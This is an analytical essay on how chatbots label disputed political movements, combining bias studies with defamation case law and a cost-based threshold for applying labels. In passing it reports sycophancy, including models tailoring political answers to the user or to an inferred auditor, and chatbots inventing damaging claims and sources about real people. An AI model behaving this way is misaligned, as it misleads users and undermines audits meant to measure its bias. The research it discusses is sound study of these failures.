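Another kind of test gives models fixed categories and checks whether they apply them equally to everyone. In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (Muki and Owolabi, 2026), models sorted 1,000 events from Nigeria and 1,000 from Cameroon into six categories, including battles, protests and violence against civilians. Half the events involved state forces and half other armed groups. The categories and correct answers came from the Armed Conflict Location & Event Data project (ACLED), whose staff classify political violence around the world.

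Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, classified up to 18.29% of legitimate battles as attacks on civilians but never classified an attack on civilians as a battle. In a description of a movement, the equivalent mistake would be a *false label*, where the model labels a group that does not meet the criterion in use. The opposite mistake would be a *missed label*, where the model fails to label a group that does. A model that makes only one of these mistakes has a systematic leaning, which you can't detect from its overall error rate.

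Some models' recognition of attacks on civilians also depended on who carried them out. In Nigeria, Mistral 7B recognised such attacks 22.5 percentage points less often when state forces were responsible. It showed no clear difference in Cameroon, and Gemma showed none in either country. Results from one model or country therefore don't reliably predict results for others.

The models were also highly sensitive to wording. Adding phrases that discredited one of the parties changed the classification in up to 66.7% of cases in Cameroon and 34.2% in Nigeria, although the researchers had chosen fairly unambiguous events. A chatbot that reads a hostile press report about a movement faces the same difficulty, because it has to separate what the group did from how the reporter describes it.

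Muki and Owolabi then trained two models on about 81,000 African events that ACLED had already classified. These models were right at least 94% of the time, and loaded wording hardly changed their answers. Learning a criterion from thousands of examples evidently worked far better than reading the category names in a prompt. But the researchers report that in Nigeria the models still classed state forces as legitimate 36.5% more often than non-state groups in the same tactical situation.

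The four untrained models were much smaller than the ones behind the leading chatbots, so these error rates do not apply to ChatGPT or Claude. The training method would be hard to copy for disputed movements because scholars of extremism have no agreed list of groups that a model could learn from, whereas ACLED has one set of rules and a staff that applies them.

### Associations with Arabs and Muslims

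A model that associates a whole people or religion with terrorism may call one of their organisations terrorist on less evidence. Saeed, Abdul-Mageed and Shehata (2025), in *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes*, tested for such associations by having four 2024 models write 100,800 debates in seven languages. In the debates on terrorism, one expert defended peace efforts and the other argued that these efforts undermined cultural values and long-standing struggles. The model had to choose a group for each role from a shuffled list of Westerners, Arabs, South Asians, Indians and Africans.

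If a model had assigned the roles evenly, each group would have received each role about 20% of the time. In English, the models chose Arabs as the opponents of peace in 89.3% to 99.5% of the terrorism debates. The lowest figure in any language was 78.5%, for GPT-4o in Arabic.

This design probably exaggerates how often users would meet the stereotype. The models had to choose a group, and the prompt labelled the second role the "stereotyped-region expert", so a model could have been naming the group that people most often stereotype without endorsing the stereotype. Saeed and colleagues reply that the models also wrote arguments specific to the chosen group, which goes beyond recognising a prejudice. This is only partly convincing, since the prompt called for those arguments too. Still, models from four companies made nearly the same choice, and they presumably learned the association from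 similar text.

The prejudice also shifted with the language, which testing only in English would not have shown. In debates about religion, Llama 3 gave the stereotyped role to Arabs 94.8% of the time in English and to Indians 62.1% of the time in Hindi.

*MIRAGE* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) proposes a cleaner comparison, using 1,200 prompts, each in five versions that differ only in whether the person is Muslim, Christian, Jewish, Hindu or secular. Any systematic difference in the answers must come from that word. The paper cites a 2021 study in which GPT-3, given a sentence about two Muslims walking into a place, continued it with violence in about 66% of trials. *MIRAGE* itself is a draft with only placeholder figures, so it is not yet evidence about how today's models behave.

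Mohammad and Sheikh add news reports to some prompts. The reports cover neutral subjects, conflicts more than three years old, or conflicts from the past month. This would be especially useful for assessing chatbots that search the web. If answers about Muslims became harsher only with recent conflict news, such a chatbot could describe a Muslim charity less favourably in the week after an attack, although the charity had done nothing new.

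### Answers that follow the asker

Models also tend to agree with the person asking, which researchers call *sycophancy*. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) defines it as aligning with a user's stated or implied views instead of giving a neutral or objective answer. Researchers at the State University of Campinas in Brazil tested 21 models, including versions of GPT and Gemini, and found that all of them adjusted their answers to the user's political leaning. *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization* (La Banca, 2026) reports that the researchers advise users to ask for more balanced responses. But a user who wants to hear that a rival party is extremist has little reason to ask for balance.

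Sycophancy may also distort the tests that researchers use to measure bias. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) analyses 30,990 responses from six models. Every model's answers shifted when the asker claimed a party identity, by different amounts for the left and the right. The paper argues that models infer who is giving them a political questionnaire and tailor their answers to that person. If so, some of the left-wing bias found in earlier tests may be a response to the presumed researcher, and ordinary voters might get different answers.

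The same paper identifies a flaw in the most widely used questionnaire, the Political Compass Test. Of its 62 statements, 36 express right-wing views and 20 express left-wing ones, so a model that tends to agree with everything will look more right-wing than it is. Yes-or-no questions about movements have a similar flaw, because such a model will answer "yes" to "Is this group extremist?" more often than it should, whatever the group's politics.

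Different questions can legitimately get different answers. Someone who asks "Why do people defend these terrorists?" about Palestine Action wants to understand its supporters, while someone who asks "Why is the media smearing Palestine Action?" wants to understand its critics. Both should still learn that the group damaged property and that Britain bans it. If a model mentions the damage only to opponents and the court challenge to the ban only to supporters, each user gets a true account that confirms what they already thought.

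A model's answer can also depend on the stated purpose of a request. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes tests on violent extremism. Mythos 5.1 was slightly more willing than its predecessor to speak as an extremist character when the user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise. This finding concerns what the model will write for a user, not how it labels groups.

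### Anthropic's paired-prompt test

The best-known test of whether models treat left and right equally comes from a developer, Anthropic, which released 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 political topics in November 2025. Each pair sets the same kind of task from opposite political sides. One prompt might be for an essay in favour of stricter gun laws and the other for an essay against them. The nine types of task include essays, humorous stories and attempts to persuade the user.

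A Claude model then grades the two answers for *even-handedness*, which means engaging with both requests in similar depth and quality. It also checks whether each answer acknowledges opposing views and whether the tested model refused.

| Test | Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| November 2025 | Grok 4 | 96% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
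| November 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| November 2025 | GPT-5 | 89% |
| November 2025 | Llama 4 | 66% |
| April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 95% |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 98.3% |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 94.9% |

Fortune (2025) gives Sonnet 4.5 a score of 94%, while Axios gives both Claude models 95%. The difference is unimportant, and eWeek's *Anthropic* calls the top four scores "basically a statistical tie". The later results are hard to compare with the earlier ones because Anthropic has since updated the test.

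Anthropic was grading its own product with its own model, so it also had OpenAI's GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* gives two reasons. GPT-5 sometimes accepted pairs in which one answer merely said the issue was complex and people disagreed, and pairs in which both answers were helpful but one argued its case much better. The Claude grader marked both kinds of pair as uneven. Anthropic also could not fully match the two graders' thresholds, because the Claude grader used the probabilities behind its verdicts, which GPT-5 does not provide.

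Llama 4's low score therefore depends partly on how strictly the grader interprets "even-handed". The stricter interpretation seems right for descriptions of movements. If a chatbot describes one group's crimes in detail but reports only that opinions differ about another, it has not treated them equally, even though each answer looks acceptable by itself.

The September 2026 result for Mythos 5.1 comes from tests without a system prompt. Anthropic attributes the improvement over Mythos 5 to more even treatment of requests for humorous stories that argue a position and requests for attempts to persuade the user. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. With the standard system prompt, Fable 5.1 performed about as well as other recent Claude models.

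These scores measure whether a model will argue for either side of an American topic when a user asks it to in a single exchange. They don't measure how the model describes a group. A model could write equally good speeches for and against banning antifa and still call antifa "activists" and the Proud Boys "extremists" when a user asks who they are.

A Washington Post investigation of 2026 models suggests that a model can have one of the two skills without the other. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93%. Grok and Arya, a chatbot that the company Gab markets to conservatives, both leaned left more often than not. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5, had scored 89% on Anthropic's test. Both results could be accurate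 if OpenAI's models argue either side on request but tend towards one side when the user does not specify one.

The newspaper tested political issues rather than groups, so its result does not prove that the models treat left-wing and right-wing groups differently. The result also depends on someone's judgement of which arguments count as left-leaning. Axios notes that a model focused on factual accuracy can appear biased when the facts favour one side of a dispute. Similarly, if one side of politics has more groups that meet a definition of extremism in a given country and decade, an accurate model will apply the label to that side more often.

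### A direct test of how models describe movements

No one seems to have published a study that checks chatbots' descriptions of disputed movements against a stated criterion. Researchers could build a two-part study from the methods above.

In the first part, researchers would choose about 40 real movements from the left, the right, religious politics and separatism, in several countries. For each movement, they would compile a file with its legal status by country and date, its documented acts, who carried them out, and its replies to accusations. People who disagree about the movement should approve the file before testing begins, because otherwise they will argue about the facts after seeing the results.

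Each model would then get the same questions in five languages and four wordings, ranging from "What is this group?" to questions that assume the group deserves praise or blame. The researchers would ask as a supporter, as an opponent and with no stated view, and would repeat every question ten times to separate real differences from chance. That gives 24,000 answers per model, slightly fewer than the 25,200 that Saeed and colleagues collected from each model they tested. The researchers should run at least part of the test with web search on, since many users get their answers that way.

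For each answer, graders would record:

- whether the legal status is correct and names a country
- whether the label is in the model's own voice or names a source
- whether the answer omits serious acts or ascribes them to the wrong people
- whether the model refused

A model could do most of this grading, but people with different politics should check a large sample without knowing which chatbot wrote the answers.

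Real movements never match exactly, which limits what this part can show about left and right. The Proud Boys have members and leaders, for example, while antifa is a loose movement without a central organisation. If a chatbot describes them differently, it may be responding to this difference in structure.

The second part would therefore use invented movements, as Mohammad and Sheikh do with invented people. The researchers would write a file about a group that breaks into buildings and wrecks equipment, then change only its cause, from closing arms factories to closing abortion clinics. They would give the model a definition of extremism and ask whether the group meets it. The label should be the same for both causes, provided the definition does not depend on the cause. Some definitions do, including Cassam's account of extremist methods, so the researchers would have to avoid those.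 The models' answers might also be better than usual if the file resembles a test, which is a reason to run both parts.

Counting labels alone would be misleading. Suppose that 12 of 20 right-wing groups and 6 of 20 left-wing groups meet the chosen definition of extremism. A model that labels exactly those 18 groups as extremist is consistent, although it labels twice as many on the right. If it instead labelled nine groups on each side, it would look balanced but would have missed at least three on the right and wrongly labelled at least three on the left.

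## Whether a label is a statement of fact: defamation law

A group that a chatbot wrongly calls extremist may want the developer to correct the answer, pay for the harm, or both. If the developer does not resolve the complaint, the usual legal route is a claim for *defamation*, the publication of a false statement that damages someone's reputation. The claim fails if the statement cannot be true or false, so a court may have to decide whether "extremist" or "hate group" states a fact. An American appeals court has avoided deciding this for "hate group". German courts usually treat political labels as opinions, but they readily forbid false statements of fact.

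### What a plaintiff has to prove

In the United States the basic rules come from state law and vary a little. The appeals judge Wilson (2021), in *Coral Ridge Ministries Media v. Amazon.com*, summarises those of Alabama. The person or group that sues (the plaintiff) has to show that:

- the defendant published the statement, which only means that it reached someone other than the plaintiff
- the statement was about the plaintiff
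- it was false, and bad enough to damage the plaintiff's reputation
- the defendant was at least negligent
- it caused a specific loss, or was of a kind for which the law doesn't require proof of one

The First Amendment's guarantee of free speech adds further conditions when the plaintiff is a public figure. One is that the statement must be "sufficiently factual to be susceptible of being proved true or false". The phrase comes from a 1990 Supreme Court ruling, which also established that putting "in my opinion" in front of an accusation does not make it an opinion. "In my opinion, the treasurer is a thief" still implies that the treasurer stole something. A writer who sets out true facts and draws a harsh conclusion from them is usually safe from liability, because readers can judge the conclusion for themselves.

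Reports of a movement's conduct and statements of its legal status are plainly factual by this test. Labels are harder to classify, and older cases reached different results. In 1969 the magazine of the John Birch Society, an anti-communist organisation, called the Chicago lawyer Elmer Gertz a "Leninist" and a "Communist-fronter" and suggested that he had a criminal record. He had none, and he eventually won $400,000 in damages. In 1976 a federal appeals court in New York held that a critic's use of "fascist" and "radical right" to describe the conservative writer William F. Buckley was too imprecise to count as a statement of fact.

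The two results may differ because a criminal record can be verified, whereas people can argue indefinitely about who belongs to the radical right. On this reading, "terrorist" is riskier than "extremist" because many readers will take it to mean that the group has used violence. "Far-right" carries little risk. "Hate group" falls in between and has produced the most relevant litigation.

### The actual malice rule

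A public figure must also prove *actual malice*, which means the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The Supreme Court created this rule in 1964, after an Alabama official sued the New York Times over an advertisement for the civil rights movement that contained minor errors. The justices reasoned that people who can lose a lawsuit over any honest mistake will say less about public affairs.

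Wilson explains that a plaintiff proves "actual malice" by showing that the speaker had serious doubts about the truth of the statement. Spite is irrelevant despite the name, so someone who hates a group and sincerely believes a false accusation against it is protected. The evidence must also be "clear and convincing", which is a higher standard than most civil claims require. Private individuals usually have to prove only negligence.

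Many disputed movements are public figures, since they campaign on public questions and seek attention. Coral Ridge Ministries and the Dustin Inman Society, which both sued the SPLC, conceded that they were. A small religious community that had never sought publicity might count as a private figure and have a much easier case to win.

The rule has opponents on the Supreme Court. When the justices declined to hear Coral Ridge's case in June 2022, Clarence Thomas dissented alone. Thomas (2022), in *Coral Ridge Ministries Media, Inc. v. Southern Poverty Law Center*, called the rulings behind the rule "policy-driven decisions masquerading as constitutional law". On 29 June 2026 the court turned down another request to overrule them, from Alan Dershowitz, a lawyer who had sued CNN, and Neil Gorsuch joined Thomas's dissent. Thomas (2026), in *Dershowitz v. Cable News Network, Inc*, argues that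 the generation that wrote the Constitution thought public figures had, if anything, stronger defamation claims than other people. Four justices must agree to hear a case, so the rule looks secure for now. If the court abandoned it, the labelling cases below could be decided differently, because the appeals court in *Coral Ridge* relied only on this rule and the Dustin Inman Society's one timely claim also failed because of it.

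### Coral Ridge and the meaning of "hate group"

Coral Ridge sued the SPLC for listing it as an anti-LGBTQ hate group. It said that people understand "hate group" to mean "groups that engage in violence and crime", and that it did neither. On appeal it defined the term more simply, as a group that hates. It also said it did not meet the SPLC's own definition, because it had never attacked or maligned anyone for homosexual conduct.

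The trial judge dismissed the claim in 2019 for two independent reasons. The first was that "hate group" has a "highly debatable and ambiguous meaning", so nobody could prove the label false. The second was that Coral Ridge had alleged no facts suggesting that the SPLC doubted its own listing.

In July 2021 the appeals court upheld the dismissal for the second reason only. It left open whether anyone could define the term in a way that could be proved false. In a footnote, Wilson wrote that there was "a fair debate" on that question, and that the SPLC had complicated the debate by publishing its own definition.

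That complication affects any developer thinking of publishing a criterion for labels. A published definition gives a court something to test. Whether Coral Ridge has maligned gay people as a class is still partly a matter of judgement, but it is a more definite question than whether the group is hateful. However, Wilson found it hard to see how the SPLC could be misleading readers when anyone could look up how it defined the label. Publishing a criterion therefore makes a label somewhat easier to disprove, but the publisher harder to accuse of deceit. As long as actual malice decides most of these cases, the second effect probably matters more.

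### What the court decided in King v. SPLC

D.A. King and the Dustin Inman Society first sued the SPLC in 2020 over the label "anti-immigrant hate group". A judge dismissed that suit, following the reasoning of *Coral Ridge*. King and the society filed a new suit in April 2022 instead of asking to amend the old one, and by then Alabama's two-year limit had expired for most of their claims.

In April 2023, the judge in the second suit, *King et al v. The Southern Poverty Law Center, Inc*, refused to dismiss it (Watkins, 2023). He held that "anti-immigrant", and the SPLC's statement that the society vilified all immigrants, were factual claims that someone could check. Audiences expect political commentators to exaggerate, but the SPLC raises money as an expert investigator of hate groups. A plaintiff could make a similar argument about a chatbot, because people consult chatbots for information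 and developers promote them for that purpose.

Another judge, Corey Maze, took over the case and ruled for the SPLC on 7 January 2026. His opinion for the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama, *The Estate of Donald A. King v. The Southern Poverty Law Center* (2026), resolves the claims one by one.

| What the SPLC published | Who claimed | Why the claim failed |
|---|---|---|
| The hate group listings of 2018, 2019 and 2020 | King and the society | Too late |
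| The profile's statement that the society "focuses on vilifying all immigrants" | King | Too late, because the SPLC had not changed the sentence since January 2019 |
| The 2021 listing | King | It did not mention him |
| The 2021 listing | The society | No evidence of actual malice |

The last claim depended on what Keegan Hankes, the SPLC official who approved the 2021 listing, had believed. Maze wrote that whether Hankes was right was "beside the point". The society did not dispute that Hankes had no reason to doubt that it met the SPLC's definition. It also accepted the SPLC's broad use of "immigrant", and King had agreed that "anti-immigrant" fitted his group in that sense.

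Judge Maze held that the First Amendment allows the SPLC to "craft and apply its own definitions, perhaps even unfair ones", provided it reasonably believes that the definitions and the resulting statements are accurate. He did not classify the label as an opinion, though the Washington Times (2026) could easily give that impression by reporting that the SPLC was entitled to publish "its own opinions". He came closest to calling anything an opinion in a footnote about the profile, where he said that the word "all" in "vilifying all immigrants" was exaggeration. The claim about the profile had already failed because it was brought too late. Maze also acknowledged that the society might be able to persuade a juror that the SPLC had defamed it under state law.

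The ruling therefore doesn't establish that "hate group" is a statement of opinion, or that the society is a hate group. A chatbot that summarised the case from headlines could easily get either point wrong.

The society has appealed. O'Neil (2026), in *Judge Blocked Conservatives From Discovery, Then Dismissed the Case*, describes the 81-page brief that its lawyers filed in April. They argue that Maze:

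- refused them the SPLC's internal documents on how it lists groups, then ruled against them for lack of evidence
- used the time limit to keep out evidence from 2018 and earlier, when it should only bar old claims
- accepted the SPLC's own meaning of "anti-immigrant" without asking how an ordinary reader would take it
- wrongly treated the unchanged profile as a single publication from 2019

The appeal still appears to be pending. The first argument may be the strongest, since a plaintiff can hardly prove what an organisation believed without seeing its records. But the society would still have to address its own concession that Hankes had no doubts. The third argument matters most for chatbots. If readers' understanding were decisive, a chatbot that used "anti-immigrant" without explaining it would be in a weaker position than the SPLC, which publishes what it means by the term.

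The time limit for suing may also protect chatbot companies less. Alabama's exception for repeated publications covers only word-for-word repetition, and a chatbot words its answer differently each time. A court could treat each answer as a new statement with its own two-year limit.

### Walters, Starbuck and the first cases about models

Section 230, a 1996 US law, normally makes websites immune from suits over what their users post. In *Can AI Libel You?*, a discussion recorded in July 2026, the law professors Volokh and Bambauer (2026) explain that it does not protect developers from suits over text their AI generates, mainly because no user wrote it.

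OpenAI won the first important ruling, in a Georgia court in May 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint, and it falsely answered that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of fraud and embezzlement. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, reports that the court found a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the answer to state "actual facts", partly because ChatGPT had warned him. Daily Journal's *AI defamation suits test anti-SLAPP shields and speaker rights* reports that the court also found no actual malice and no negligence, and that Walters had conceded he suffered no harm.

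The law professor Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks the case was weak, but notes that the court implied a developer cannot have acted with actual malice if it took steps against invented facts. Every large developer takes some such steps, so that reasoning would protect them all, however badly a particular model performed.

The activist Robby Starbuck, who had already settled with Meta, sued Google in October 2025. On 24 July 2026, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the suit, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). Starbuck complains of 22 statements that Google's AI tools made between August and October 2025, none of which is a political label. They include claims that several women had accused him of sexual assault, that he took part in the attack on the Capitol, that he had a criminal conviction for assault and that he shot a man in the leg. The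 complaint mentions as background that Bard, an earlier Google chatbot, falsely linked him to a white supremacist in 2023, but he is not suing over that.

Google did not argue that the statements were true. For the purposes of its motion, it assumed that AI output can be defamatory, so Adams did not have to decide whether it can. At this stage, a Delaware judge accepts the plaintiff's allegations and asks only whether the plaintiff could possibly win. The ruling mostly lists what Starbuck may be able to prove.

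To show publication, Starbuck alleged that two people had approached him about false claims they got from Google's AI, and that the AI had generated a statement that it gave false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he could not call its AI a habitual liar and then rely on its output. Adams replied that she could not assume the figure was false before the two sides had exchanged evidence. Delaware law does not require Starbuck to show that anyone believed the statements. His lawyer conceded that having to identify the two people could become a problem later.

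**Notice.** Starbuck complained on X in December 2023 and February 2024, and a Google employee corresponded with him before resigning. His lawsuit relies more on two letters that Google's legal department received on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements. Adams, who had not seen the letters, held that they might have identified the same falsehoods and reached people at Google who could have acted on them.

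If Google's staff knew about the falsehoods and let them continue, that could be evidence of actual malice, as could the AI's tendency to invent sources. Starbuck also alleged that the AI had produced a confession to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams allowed even this allegation because she could not rule out that the AI understood its own design. It is likely to look much weaker once experts testify, since chatbots often produce confessions when users press for them.

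Adams distinguished the Walters case mainly because that court had evidence about the warnings and the circumstances, while she had none. She would not consider Google's disclaimers yet. She also held that Starbuck's fear of attacks on himself and his family was enough, for now, to count as harm.

Google says that most of the allegations concern Bard's errors, which it addressed in 2023, and that "if you're creative enough, you can prompt a chatbot to say something misleading" (quoted in ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*). That would be a good defence if nobody except Starbuck and his helpers had seen the statements.

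### Whose state of mind counts

Actual malice depends on what the publisher believed, and it is unclear whose belief a court should examine when a model wrote the sentence. A plaintiff suing an institution has to show that the people responsible for the publication had the required state of mind. At a newspaper these people are the reporter and the editor, and at the SPLC it was Hankes. But nobody at Google read the sentence about the shooting before a user did.

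Developers can argue that no one had the required state of mind, because no human chose what the model invented. *Can AI Defame?*, a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists this among the available defences. If courts accepted it without limits, a public figure could almost never win, however often a developer ignored corrections. The opposite argument is that developers know their models invent things and should be liable for all of it. Walters made a version of this argument and lost. If courts accepted it, every false answer about a public figure would count as malicious, and the state-of-mind requirement would no longer protect developers.

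The theory in Starbuck's case avoids both extremes by looking at what particular employees knew after a warning. It works best for factual claims, because staff can check evidence such as a court record showing that a group's founder has no convictions. A letter that says only "We are not extremists" shows just that the group objects. Courts have long held that a bare denial does not prove malice, because almost everyone denies an accusation.

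Another route to liability may matter more for labels. If an employee writes a system prompt or training example that tells the model to call a movement terrorist, a court can ask what that employee believed, because a person made the decision. A developer with an explicit criterion would then be in roughly the SPLC's position, and would be fairly safe if its staff applied the criterion honestly.

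A company that records and investigates complaints will know more about its model's errors, and a plaintiff could use those records against it. Lawyers may therefore advise developers to keep their appeals process narrow, even though ignoring complaints does not reliably protect a company. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that deliberately avoiding the truth can amount to actual malice.

The malice rule may not apply to a private business. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025, saying that an AI summary had falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company. If the courts treat Wolf River as a private plaintiff, it will probably only have to show that Google was careless.

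### German law

German courts draw a similar line between facts and opinions but attach different consequences to it. A person who makes a damaging statement of fact generally has to show that it is true. Even harsh opinions have strong constitutional protection, unless they are mere abuse or the other side's interests outweigh them. German law has no actual malice rule. A plaintiff who only wants an order against repetition does not have to prove fault, so the court does not need to consider what the developer's staff believed.

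Campact, a campaigning organisation that relies on donations, used this procedure against xAI after Grok falsely stated on X that taxpayers' money funded the group. In September 2025 the regional court in Hamburg issued an interim injunction forbidding xAI to spread the claim. The court attributed the statement to xAI because it appeared on Grok's own account. In the United States, Campact might have spent years seeking evidence of what xAI's engineers knew.

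The remedy is also limited, since the order covers only one claim about funding. A company that breaches such an order risks a fine of up to €250,000, but it cannot easily guarantee that its model will never repeat the claim in other words. To comply, it may have to filter answers about the plaintiff, and a crude filter could also block true statements.

A Munich court gave judgment on Google's AI overviews, the summaries at the top of search results, on 28 May 2026. A list of links points to what other people have written, but an AI summary combines several pages into new sentences that can be false even if every page is accurate. A company that composes such sentences has a weaker claim to be a mere intermediary, though it has more room to argue the point for a summary with visible links than for a post on Grok's own account.

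Speakers have much more freedom to use political labels. A lawyer called another lawyer *rechtsradikal* (radical right) in an internet forum because of articles he had published. Lower courts forbade the description, but in 2012 the Federal Constitutional Court set their rulings aside and treated the word as an opinion, which cannot be proved correct with evidence.

Campact benefited from this freedom too when a Hamburg court ruled that it may call the dairy entrepreneur Theo Müller a supporter of the AfD. "Supporter" is a borderline case because it could mean that he gave the party money, which can be checked, or that he sympathises with it, which is a judgement about his conduct. German courts generally expect a damaging opinion to have some basis in fact. Müller has acknowledged meeting the party's co-leader, Alice Weidel, and such contacts can help to provide that basis.

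In Hamburg, then, Campact could stop a false claim about its own funding and go on using a political label for someone else, which fits the German approach. The AfD could get an order against the domestic intelligence service in Cologne but would struggle to get one against a newspaper using the same word, because state bodies have no freedom of opinion to rely on and need legal grounds for what they publish about a party.

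### Why attribution does not always protect

Naming the source of a label is not a general defence. In most legal systems, a person who repeats a defamatory accusation is liable as if he had made it. "A former member says the founder stole the donations" can damage the founder as much as "The founder stole the donations", and proving that the former member said it is not enough to avoid liability.

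American defamation law makes an exception for fair and accurate reports of official proceedings, so a chatbot can normally report a court's ruling or the charges in an indictment. A narrower privilege covers neutral reports of accusations. It dates from 1977, when a federal appeals court in New York protected a newspaper article reporting that the National Audubon Society, a conservation body, had accused certain scientists of being paid to lie about pesticides. The court protected the article because a responsible and prominent organisation had made serious charges against public figures, and the reporter had conveyed them accurately without endorsing them. Other courts have rejected the privilege, including Pennsylvania's highest court in 2004, and the US Supreme Court has never adopted it.

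English law has a comparable defence for accurate and impartial accounts of a dispute. In 2007 it protected *Searchlight*, an anti-fascist magazine that had reported, without taking sides, accusations of theft and threats between rival factions of the far-right British National Party. A newspaper had lost a similar argument the year before because it had embraced and embellished the accusations it reported.

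A chatbot could meet these conditions by reporting that the SPLC lists a group, including the group's reply and adding nothing else. It would probably fail if it repeated accusations from an anonymous forum, or introduced accusations with "Its disturbing record includes". Attribution also gives no protection if the model invented it. Saying that the SPLC lists a group is a claim of fact, and it is false if no such listing exists.

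Accurate quotations can also create a false impression when combined. In 2017 a political advertisement against Roy Moore, a Senate candidate in Alabama, placed extracts from news reports about alleged sexual misconduct next to each other. Moore said that the sequence implied something that no single report had claimed, and a jury awarded him $8.2 million in 2022. After years of litigation, a federal appeals court reversed the verdict in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Roy Moore’s $8 Million Defamation Award Reversed on Appeal* (2026). Chatbots often combine extracts in the same way.

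An attributed label is safer to repeat than an attributed accusation, mainly because the label may be too vague to prove false. If "hate group" is that vague, repeating it is no riskier than saying it first. The defense of a model's output that repeats the SPLC's listing would depend much more on the privileges for neutral reporting if a court someday held that the term can be proved false.

### Why a loose movement usually cannot sue

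Defamation law protects identifiable people and organisations. Antifa has no central body that could bring a claim, and a statement about the whole movement does not identify any particular supporter. In a 1952 case over a book that insulted staff at the Neiman-Marcus department store in Dallas, a federal court allowed a group of the store's 25 salesmen to sue but not a group of its 382 saleswomen, because a remark about so many people does not identify any one of them.

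A named organisation with legal standing can sue, as Coral Ridge did, and so can its leader if the statement is about the leader. King lost his part of the claim over the 2021 listing because the SPLC had named only the society. A chatbot that writes "the hate group led by D.A. King" might therefore give King a claim that the listing did not. The rules for political parties vary by country. English courts do not let a party sue for defamation, although its politicians can. German parties do go to court over what others publish about them.

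A developer concerned only with lawsuits would therefore take care when describing an incorporated ministry but not when describing a leaderless movement. Individuals in either kind of group can still sue over statements about themselves. If a model says that a named student belongs to antifa and took part in a riot, the student can sue, even though antifa cannot.

### Statements ranked by legal risk

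The rulings suggest a rough order for statements about a named group or its leader. The order is an inference from a small number of cases, and its details vary by country. All the examples are invented.

| Risk | Statement | Why it ranks here |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | "Its founder has a conviction for assault." (There is none.) | Checkable, damaging and about a named person |
| High | "The United States has designated it a terrorist organisation." (It has not.) | Anyone can look it up, and the error may cost the group its bank account |
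| Fairly high | "A former member says its founder stole donations." | Repeats an accusation of crime, and the neutral-report privilege may not apply |
| Medium | "It is a terrorist group", with no reasons | Implies violence that may not have happened |
| Lower | "It is extremist, because its programme calls for expelling a religious minority." | An opinion based on a stated fact, safe if the programme really contains this |
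| Lowest | "The SPLC lists it as a hate group, by which it means a group that maligns a whole class of people. The group denies this." | True as a report, with the criterion and the reply included |

Accusing someone of theft carries a higher defamation risk than calling them "extremist", even when only the theft accusation is attributed to a source, because it asserts a crime. Developers who train their models to attribute every claim but take no other precautions would misjudge which statement is riskier.

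The ranking also covers only false labels. A group can sue over one, but people it has threatened generally have no defamation claim when a chatbot describes the group too mildly. Developers who want to avoid lawsuits will therefore tend to leave labels out, whatever the evidence about the group.

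## How much evidence a label should need

Developers who fear lawsuits have a reason to leave labels out, even when readers need a warning. A developer that also cares about those readers has to decide how much evidence a model should need before it labels a group. The amount depends on how bad a false label is compared with a missed one.

### The threshold

Let p be the probability that a group meets the criterion in use, given the evidence. Assume that a correct answer costs nothing.

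- If the model applies the label, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C(false label).
- If the model withholds the label, it is wrong with probability p, so the expected cost is p × C(missed label).

Applying the label is the better choice when the first cost is smaller than the second, which works out as:

p > C(false label) / (C(false label) + C(missed label))

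This applies a general principle from Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), that the best answer is the one with the lowest expected harm. If a false label is nine times as harmful as a missed one, the threshold is 9 / (9 + 1), or 0.9. If the two are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5, and the model should label any group that more likely than not meets the criterion. American defamation law also treats one mistake as worse than the other when it requires "clear and convincing" evidence from public figures.

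The formula covers only two options, labeling a group or leaving the label out, but a model can also attribute the label to someone. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) shows that a third option, declining to choose, reduces total loss if a system uses it only when its expected loss is lower than that of either choice. Attribution also carries a loss, because it repeats an accusation and leaves readers to assess it themselves. Suppose that loss is 0.3, on a scale where a missed label counts as 1 and a false label as 9. The model should then use the label in its own voice only when p is above about 0.97, leave it out when p is below 0.3, and attribute it in between. A better attributed answer would lower the 0.3 and widen the range in which the model should attribute.

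### Who bears each cost

A false label mainly harms the group and people connected with it. Coral Ridge lost access to Amazon's charity scheme because of the SPLC's listing, and a gunman used the SPLC's website to find the Family Research Council. Official labels do more damage. Police have arrested some 4,200 people, many of them elderly, for showing support for Palestine Action, according to a campaign group cited in *UK government defends Palestine Action ban in Supreme Court* (Al-Monitor, 2026). But those arrests enforce a criminal law, and a chatbot's wording has no legal force.

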